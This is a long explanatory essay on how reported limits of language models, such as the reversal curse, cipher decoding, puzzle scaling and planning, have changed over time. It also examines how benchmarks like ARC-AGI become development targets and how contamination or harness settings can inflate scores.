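This limit probably comes from how models learn. Training a model to predict the next word of "A is B" changes its weights so that B becomes more likely after A, but that step doesn't make A more likely after B. The limit applies only to facts a model has to recall from training. If the prompt contains "A is B", GPT-4 can work out the reverse.

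For well-documented facts, the problem is now much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues asked 13 models about 2,150 Wikipedia facts in both directions. They counted only facts that a model could reproduce when it saw the original passage up to the missing word. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reverse ones correctly. Reasoning cut that gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection but could not always retrieve the answer.

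However, the models may have been trained on many of these facts in both orders. A stricter test requires control over the training data. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about fictitious celebrities, some in one order only, and then trained it to reason about what it had learned. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the names it could retrieve and what each person was known for until one fitted, so it was still retrieving facts in the order it had learned them.

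This guessing and checking worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. But the success rate on a single attempt was still low, and far below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt. The model also had only 120 names to check, and going through everyone in its training data would be much harder.

Other researchers have changed the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) added seemingly uninformative statements to the training data, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about married couples from zero to nearly 50%.

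These methods may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in words hidden from the training sentences. One method reached 86.4% accuracy on reversed facts about fictitious celebrities, while standard training stayed near zero. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the first item in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it. Inside the models, "A is B" and its reverse also looked like two separate memories. The training seems to store the reverse as a second fact without teaching the model to derive it from the first.

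A model could also learn to reverse statements that it shouldn't. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid one. For example, all dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs. A test of any fix should therefore include statements like this.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

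A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a long-standing internet convention and is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12, although both are equally easy to decode. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each shift. GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 version correctly, but decoded the shift-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

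Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation with no everyday use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4's accuracy varied even within a single task, depending on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of English. It decoded 51% of ciphers when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this because pre-training rewards a model for producing probable text. They expected the model to favour such text even when the task has exactly one right answer.

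A year later, the same team tested o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between scores on common and rare tasks had almost closed. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming a word from the first letters of other words and 99.9% at forming one from the second letters. GPT-4 and the other older models had done much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks.

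Scores this high could have hidden a remaining difference, so the team made some tasks harder. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with "i", it was now noticeably better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version of the second-letter task than on the common version, though its accuracy was the same on both.

The effect of improbable answers had not shrunk in o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, a spread of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Next-word prediction therefore still affected its answers, even though o1-preview was much better at the task and decoded the hardest messages about as well as GPT-4 had decoded the easiest. O1-preview is now more than two years old, and its scores are a poor guide to how accurately current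 models decode ciphers.

### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

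The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason before answering. The models did better without reasoning on small puzzles and with it on medium ones. Every model failed on large puzzles, however much computing it could use. The researchers doubted that the models' long written reasoning was as capable as it looked.

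One reply was that the models ran out of space because they had to write out every move. This must be true for large enough puzzles, since a 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and would not fit into 30,000 tokens even at one token per move. But it does not explain all the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a new test with a 30,000-token limit in which no answer was cut off, and concludes that lack of space was not the main constraint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also reports that models used far fewer tokens once a puzzle was too hard for them. A model that was running out of space would be expected to use more, though it might have stopped early because a full answer would clearly be too long.

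A sudden collapse can also come from small, steady errors. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer, then

chance of a perfect solution = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.999, it solves 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy on whole puzzles collapses even though it is no worse at the last move than at the first. Real errors are unlikely to be this regular, but the calculation shows that complete solutions can drop sharply without a sharp drop in the ability to choose the next move.

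A more damaging reply concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that the original test included versions with no solution. For instance, a boat that holds three can get at most five pairs across under these rules. Failing to solve an impossible version shows no weakness in a model, except perhaps that it did not point out the impossibility, but failures on the solvable versions still count.

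Planning research offers some indirect evidence about later models. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-control problem without using tools. That is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so a language model can produce an answer of this length. But it was a single plan for a problem with repetitive steps, and it doesn't show that GPT-5 would reliably solve a large Tower of Hanoi.

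### Training on the task, a general method or tools

If a company had trained its model on one of these published tasks, scores should rise on that task and little elsewhere, whereas a general improvement in reasoning should raise scores on many tasks at once, including obscure ones.

The record looks more like a general improvement. In the autumn of 2024, o1-preview did far better than older models on disguised planning problems and on forming words from second letters. These tasks have little in common except that working step by step helps with both. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on all eight kinds of planning problem. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause was GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

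This does not rule out training on similar puzzles. Planning problems suit reinforcement learning well because a program can generate them and check the answers. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes a full list of its training problems. Even if the companies used such puzzles, success on new problems with random names would be a general fix rather than a fix for a single question. There is also no sign that critics' papers led to the new training method. Companies wanted models that were better at mathematics and programming, so they would have had reason to develop the method without those papers.

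Two of the reversal studies isolate the effect of reasoning better than a comparison between different models can. Calderon and colleagues changed only GPT-5's reasoning, and the gap between forward and reverse questions shrank. Chaudhry and colleagues compared a fix aimed at the task with a general one. They taught a model two similar sets of invented facts. Adding reversed statements and other consequences of the first set to the training data helped the model answer reversed questions about that set, but gave no measurable benefit on the second. Training the model to reason, again using only the first set, improved its answers on both. It helped most with questions the model could answer by combining several facts, and much less with pure reversals.

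Tools can help a model get around a limit it still has. A short program can decode a cipher or print every move of the Tower of Hanoi. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that translates planning problems into a formal planning language. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets, including the disguised blocks, and more than 90% in the fourth. Without it, GPT-5.4 did much worse. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

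A tool can also check a model's work. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1 produces better plans than earlier models but still makes mistakes, so it recommends pairing o1 with a program that tests each proposed plan. This may be the best arrangement for someone who has to rely on the plan, however capable the model is. But if a company has only worked around a failure, it can return when the tool is unavailable or the model doesn't use it.

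The original claims about planning are also more accurate if they are read as applying only to ordinary language models. Valmeekam and Kambhampati say that these models still can't plan, and they treat o1 as a new type of system, a "large reasoning model". Results from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without that kind of training, support this view, since it solved none of the 360 problems with random names. A prediction in 2023 that models trained like GPT-4 would keep failing would have been largely right, but extending it to all of OpenAI's products would have made it wrong within 16 months.

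### Old failures in new papers

In 2021 Samuel Bowman, a researcher in language technology, warned that many of his colleagues were so keen to correct exaggerated claims that they played down real progress, and that some of what they wrote about the limits of current systems was misleading or false. This happens, for example, when a paper shows a failure in one model and later papers go on citing it after better models have appeared.

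Bowman saw two harms in underestimating what language models can do. Researchers who are wrong about this lose credibility, which they need when they warn about present problems such as biased software for moderating posts or screening job applications. People who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for the much larger effects that future ones could have.

Papers have continued to cite old results. In July 2025, *Comprehension Without Competence* cited GPT-4's scores of 79% for naming celebrities' parents and 33% for the reverse as a failure that "persists in real-world scenarios", though the figures were nearly two years old. A February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's answers about Tom Cruise and his mother, though it names the model, so a careful reader can tell how old the example is. Calderon and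 colleagues published their much better results for GPT-5 that same month.

In a clearer case, Debnath and colleagues cited earlier work in their October 2026 introduction for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. Yet in their own experiment, a language model solved 67.5% of Blocksworld problems when the names were familiar. These problems were fairly short, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had also solved 68% of the far harder set from the planning competition.

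Critics can reasonably reply that they test what the public can use. OpenAI didn't give Marcus access to GPT-3 in 2020, and critics cannot test the stronger models that companies keep to themselves. Testing can also be expensive. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati spent $1,897.55 on testing o1 models in the first week, and the same number of questions cost over 20 times as much with o1-preview as with GPT-4. Some users also still get answers from older models after a better one is released, as in ChatGPT's voice mode.

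This justifies testing an older model, but not writing about the result as if it applied to every model. A general claim such as "language models cannot plan" needs checking again with each new generation, while a specific one such as "GPT-4 solved 1 of 600 disguised problems in 2023" stays true. Authors could avoid most of the harm Bowman describes by giving the model and the date whenever they cite a failure, and by running a few of the original questions on a current model before they describe the failure as current.

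### How long the limits lasted

| Limit | First report | Later result | Time between | State at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plans with disguised words | May 2023 | o1-preview solved 53% (September 2024) | 16 months | Partly overcome |
| Plans with random names | May 2023 | Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best planner on harder problems (2026) | About 3 years | Overcome by the best models |
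| Reversing well-documented facts | September 2023 | GPT-5's gap fell to 2 points with reasoning (February 2026) | 29 months | Nearly overcome, with reasoning on |
| Reversing facts seen in one order only | September 2023 | Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom succeeded on one attempt (April 2026) | 31 months | Remains, though guessing and checking helps |
| Rare versions of simple tasks | September 2023 | o1-preview scored 99.9% on second letters (October 2024) | 13 months | Mostly overcome |
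| Improbable answers | September 2023 | o1-preview decoded 47% to 92% of ciphers (October 2024) | 13 months | Remained, but a program avoids it |
| Large puzzles | June 2025 | A reply found that some had no solution (July 2025) | 1 month | Test partly faulty |

The cases in this table are famous, and whatever made them famous may be related to how they turned out. Their average of about two years may therefore be a poor guide to how long the next declared limit will last.

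Well-known cases can give a misleading estimate of how often declared limits disappear. Suppose researchers declare 100 limits, and 30 of them are gone after two years. Dramatic reversals attract attention, so 20 of those 30 become well known, compared with 10 of the 70 that remain. Looking only at the well-known cases would suggest that 67% of limits disappeared, when the true figure is 30%. The bias could also go the other way, if critics mostly repeat the failures that last. The famous cases alone don't show which effect is stronger. Choosing different famous cases, such as the altered school maths questions of GSM-Symbolic or the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, could also change the average.

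The times in the table are also approximate, because a limit may have disappeared months before anyone ran a new test. They depend on the standard for success too. Models took 16 months to overcome the limit on planning with disguised words if solving half of the short problems is enough, but about three years if they have to compete with specialised software. For a limit that remains, the time is only a minimum, and leaving such cases out would make limits seem shorter-lived than they are.

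The seven rows are also not independent evidence. Most of the improvements came from the same change, training models to reason before they answer, and o1-preview alone accounts for three rows. If that method had arrived two years later, most of the times in the table would have been longer. The next group of limits may depend on a different advance, or on none.

A fair estimate would need a list of declared limits drawn up before anyone knows the results. A researcher could take every paper from one year's conference that declared a limit, including the obscure ones, decide in advance what would count as overcoming each limit, and then run all the tests on the same later model.

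## How a benchmark turns a failure into a target

A company that reads about the car wash question learns that its model can give a silly answer, but not how often the model makes that kind of mistake, whether a rival's model does better, or whether last week's change helped. A benchmark can measure all three because its tasks and scoring rule stay the same. Anyone with access can rank models by their scores and repeat the test on next month's version.

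Speech researchers worked this way long before language models existed. In the 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave competing teams the same recordings, and a government standards body counted the words each system got wrong. Translation researchers later ran similar shared tests. One of these, WMT'14, was the main benchmark for the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers get far more credit for doing well on a benchmark than for building one. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, notes that the WMT'14 report had about 1,300 citations, while the Transformer paper had more than 160,000.

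### From a low score to a higher one

Most benchmarks never get a company's attention. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that to catch on, a benchmark needs a single headline number, correct marking, a subject that researchers care about, and at least 1,000 examples to keep the score from fluctuating. It also has to be easy to run. BIG-Bench, one of Wei's favourites, was hard to run, and he believes that is why few people used it. When several benchmarks have caught on, he thinks a key part of a team leader's job is to decide which one the team should improve on.

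The team then needs practice material, which can be published examples or new ones written by a model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, describes a simple loop for producing it. A model invents puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so that most of the hidden puzzles in the real test are fairly similar to at least one of them.

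Developers also use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data and which version of a model to release, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how companies test their models. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises the score slightly even without any improvement in the models. If 20 candidates would each get half of all possible questions right, the luckiest will score about 59% on average on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, it will score about 53%, which is one reason to follow Wei's advice about size.

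Finally, the company advertises the result. The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, include scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into working attacks). Rivals then know which scores they have to match.

Companies seldom publish what they did between a low benchmark score and a later high one, so outsiders have to guess how much training on similar tasks took place.

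### ARC-AGI, a test built to expose a failure

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A program can become superhuman at Go through a huge amount of practice and still be unable to learn anything else. To test for the ability to learn new skills efficiently, he published the puzzles that became ARC-AGI-1.

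Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the public training set, the rule is to colour yellow any area that green cells completely enclose. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers, so a small example of this rule would look like this (0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow):

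```
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0          0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0    →     0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0          0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
```

Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. The rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.

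Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A program without a language model had already reached about 20% in a 2020 competition by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. The best entries reached 53.5% using test-time training, which means briefly training a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers.

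That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on a hidden set of 100 puzzles. With 172 times as much computing power, at about $4,560 per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. Chollet had long argued that making language models bigger would not solve his puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called the result a genuine breakthrough and credited it to a new way of using the model. He also said o3 might score below 30% on his next test.

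ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored under 3%. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, found that scores were two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 whatever the approach, and inferred a fundamental limit on combining rules. Claude Opus 4.6, the survey's own best example, fitted this poorly, since its score dropped only from 93.0% to 68.8%. By November the best scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the gap had almost disappeared.

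ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the testers stop it there. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game counts for a fifteenth of the total. A model that matched the human baseline on every first level and got no further would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

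The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | – | – |
| o3, early version (December 2024) | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
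| o3, public version (April 2025) | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### How two settings changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores

GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores because of an investigation that began with a publicised failure. After GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, ARC Prize examined the model's games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation wrote out a strategy for each public game and had coding agents look for where the models' reasoning went wrong.

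OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to look at the next model's games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff found that the test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves in long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

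Publicity led to an investigation, which led to a much higher score, although nobody had improved the model. The testers had been running it without a form of memory that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT. Chollet partly accepted the point, telling The Decoder that general settings available to every customer were fair but that test software built for the benchmark was not allowed.

The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. It scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the standard software, the new model scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's settings added the other 37 points of the 92-point difference.

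A gain of 55 points in under two months is still large. With OpenAI's settings, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected models to still need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

### Targeted practice or general improvement?

OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. It said it had not trained the public version directly on them. The public version scored 53% at its medium setting, far below the early version's 75.7%. Targeting may not explain the whole difference, because ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several other changes. The public o3 was a different model that used less computing per question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. Nobody has published a test of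 the same model trained with and without the puzzles.

The foundation also found signs of practice in Google's Gemini 3. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and believe that this helps models on both puzzle tests. They don't know whether companies included it on purpose and can't estimate how much it helps. The colours are good evidence that Gemini was trained on such puzzles, but weaker evidence that this raised its score, because knowing which colour a number stands for isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

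Models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, although the public puzzles had been online since 2019, so exposure to the puzzles was not enough by itself. Scores rose sharply only when companies trained models to reason. The same training also improved performance on disguised planning problems and rare letter tasks, which are unrelated to coloured grids.

The team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition openly targeted the benchmark, using hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, and scored 24%. About a month later, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, at 37.6%. This fits Yao's argument that a method designed for one task may add 5%, while the next general model adds 30% without being designed for it. But the comparison favours Claude Opus 4.5, which cost $2.20 per puzzle, against $0.20 for the winning entry, and may also have been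 trained on similar puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, general training in reasoning was probably necessary, and practice on similar puzzles helped by an unknown amount. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge. Its hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less. The foundation tested this with specialised software that researchers had built around three of the games. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but stayed at 0% on a further game.

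A company could still generate thousands of new games in the same style. OpenAI says that its two settings do not target the benchmark, but that does not show what Astra practised on. Astra's improvement extended well beyond this benchmark, though not everywhere. It scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score on an index that combines many tests barely rose, from 60.9 to 61.2.

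A correct grid doesn't prove that the model found the intended rule, either. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined both the answers that three reasoning models gave to similar puzzles and the rules they stated. When the puzzles appeared as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but the models sometimes understood more than their scores reflected. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can use the rule again in closely related ones. The same kind of test can show whether a fix is general or only works on a single question.

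### Do easily checked tasks improve fastest?

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He names five helpful conditions:

- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking an answer takes seconds
- many answers can be checked at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- it can rank answers as better or worse, instead of only right or wrong

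He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, explains that a model can practise a checkable task by attempting it repeatedly and learning from the results.

ARC-AGI-2 fits well. A program can mark a grid instantly, and scores rose from under 3% to over 90% in about 15 months. FrontierMath Tier 4 also fits. But ARC-AGI-1 was just as easy to mark in 2020 as in 2024, and language models made almost no progress on it in between. Easy checking doesn't help while every attempt fails, as in the DeepSeek example of 16 wrong answers. Chollet and colleagues add that the model's training data must also cover the subject well enough.

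Someone also has to train a model on the task. A program can mark the car wash pairs in CORE-100 by comparing one letter, yet GPT-5.4 got many of them wrong. This doesn't refute Wei's claim, which is about what a company could achieve if it tried. Refuting it would be hard, because anyone can describe an unsolved task as not yet solvable. The claim is therefore more useful to a forecaster for ranking tasks than for predicting when they will be solved.

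*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that is a good test of the opposite case, because its tasks are slow to check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Reasonable people can disagree about that judgement. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at first. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

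Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects, but progress has been fast, which shows that models can improve quickly even at tasks that are hard to mark. This may be partly because freelance work includes many steps that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a file opens, and a model can practise those separately. Skills learned on easily marked tasks may also carry over.

The evidence for Wei's claim is also skewed by which benchmarks become popular. He notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have plenty of scores for easily checked tasks and very few for the rest. If models were improving just as fast at a task like comforting a grieving friend, hardly anyone would have measured it.

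### Would the scores have risen anyway?

Scores on a new benchmark usually start near zero, because its designers choose tasks that current models can't do, and so they have almost no room to fall. If models are improving generally, scores will rise after publication even if no company knows about the test. Regression to the mean can add to the rise when the designers kept questions because a model happened to miss them.

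The improvement on ARC-AGI-1 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The puzzles came out in 2019, and scores rose sharply in late 2024, after OpenAI had begun training models to reason, which was worth doing for mathematics and programming anyway. But the company plainly cared about the benchmark, since it included most of the public training puzzles in the training of an early version of o3 and presented the score at a launch event. Publishing the benchmark may have raised the score without causing the new method.

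Private tests can help show whether a model improved because the test tasks were published. OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench from software flaws found between June and August 2026. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on it, and Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI later changed the older model's score to 11.5%, which TNW says came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Publishing the tasks cannot have caused the rise, because they were private. But the public ExploitBench might have encouraged OpenAI to train its models for this kind of work, so benchmarks in general could still have had an effect.

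A proper test of whether publishing a benchmark leads to fixes would compare progress on a published benchmark with progress on an equally hard one, for a different kind of task, that researchers kept secret. ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles can't serve as the secret benchmark, because the kind of puzzle is publicly known.

### How long benchmarks last

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 has reached that point. ARC Prize's leaderboard for June to November 2026 has ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, is another example. Six models in OpenAI's September comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on its hardest subset.

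| Benchmark | Published | Early score | Later score | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 93.0% (February 2026) | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 3% (April 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | About 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's settings | March 2026 | Not measured | 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Not saturated at 6 months |
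| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% (at launch) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Not saturated at 13 months |

Yao wrote in April 2025 that harder benchmarks would be solved "increasingly soon", and the ARC series has followed that pattern. The times could have fallen even if the tests didn't get easier, because much stronger models were available when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and the big companies were already reporting ARC scores whenever they launched a model. The last two rows for ARC-AGI-3 show that whether a benchmark counts as saturated can depend on the software around the model.

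These famous benchmarks, like the famous declared limits, are a poor guide to the average benchmark, because a benchmark can't saturate if nobody runs it. Wei made a benchmark from images of diseased tissue, and it got about 40 citations and little attention outside medical imaging. Companies have no particular reason to train for a benchmark like that, and without new results nobody would know if models had mastered it.

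Designers are already changing what they build. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual benchmark, made of text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that experts can do in a few hours, is obsolete. A new benchmark has to drop at least one of these features or the expectation that human experts will beat the model. Dropping easy marking would make a benchmark last longer only if Wei is right about what models learn fastest, and it would make the scores less reliable.

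### The objection to tests built only from failures

A designer who wants a hard test can write many questions, try them on the best current model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to this shortcut. They agree that the usual benchmarks of the time were broken, because unreliable systems scored so highly that better ones could not stand out. But they argue that collecting failures only hides the problem, because it makes the test harder without making it a better sample of the skill it is supposed to measure.

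Samuel Bowman develops the objection in slides called *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. Such a test can't rank models fairly. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the designer keeps only the 100 questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%, though they are equally good. Keeping only the questions B got wrong would reverse the ranking. If B is similar enough to A to share half its mistakes, B scores 50% on A's failures, so models also lose points for resembling the one the designer used.

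The scores don't measure ability in absolute terms either. Anyone who makes mistakes would score 0% on a test made from those mistakes, but no one would conclude that they can't read. Bowman worries that people do draw this conclusion about models, and that low scores on such tests then contribute to exaggerated claims about what AI can't do.

He recommends a slower method, in which designers decide which abilities matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions, and check the questions thoroughly. He says the test can be small. He still considers collected failures useful, including as training data and for finding out what a proper test should cover.

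The objection applies strongly to SaliTrap and to Marcus and Davis's 2020 list, both of which kept questions because models had failed them. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation selected its games mainly by checking that people could finish them and random play could not, and made the opening levels easy for AI too. But the whole series aims at tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the foundation plans a new version whenever models catch up. A low score on the next version will show that its designers found another weakness, but not how common such weaknesses have become.

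## When a rising score overstates the improvement

A benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. The training data may have included the test questions, or many questions in the same format. The company may have tried many versions and published only the best result. The test may also be faulty, failing correct answers or passing incomplete ones. Researchers have found that these effects account for anywhere from almost none to all of an apparent gain.

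### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge numbers of web pages and people post benchmark questions there. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but training on a reworded question can help a model just as much.

Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on how much their training and test data overlap. One exception is *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), whose team compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact copies, near copies and matches in meaning.

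Researchers without access to a model's training data can write new questions that match the old ones and see whether models score lower on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the model must work out what selling price would earn him $24.

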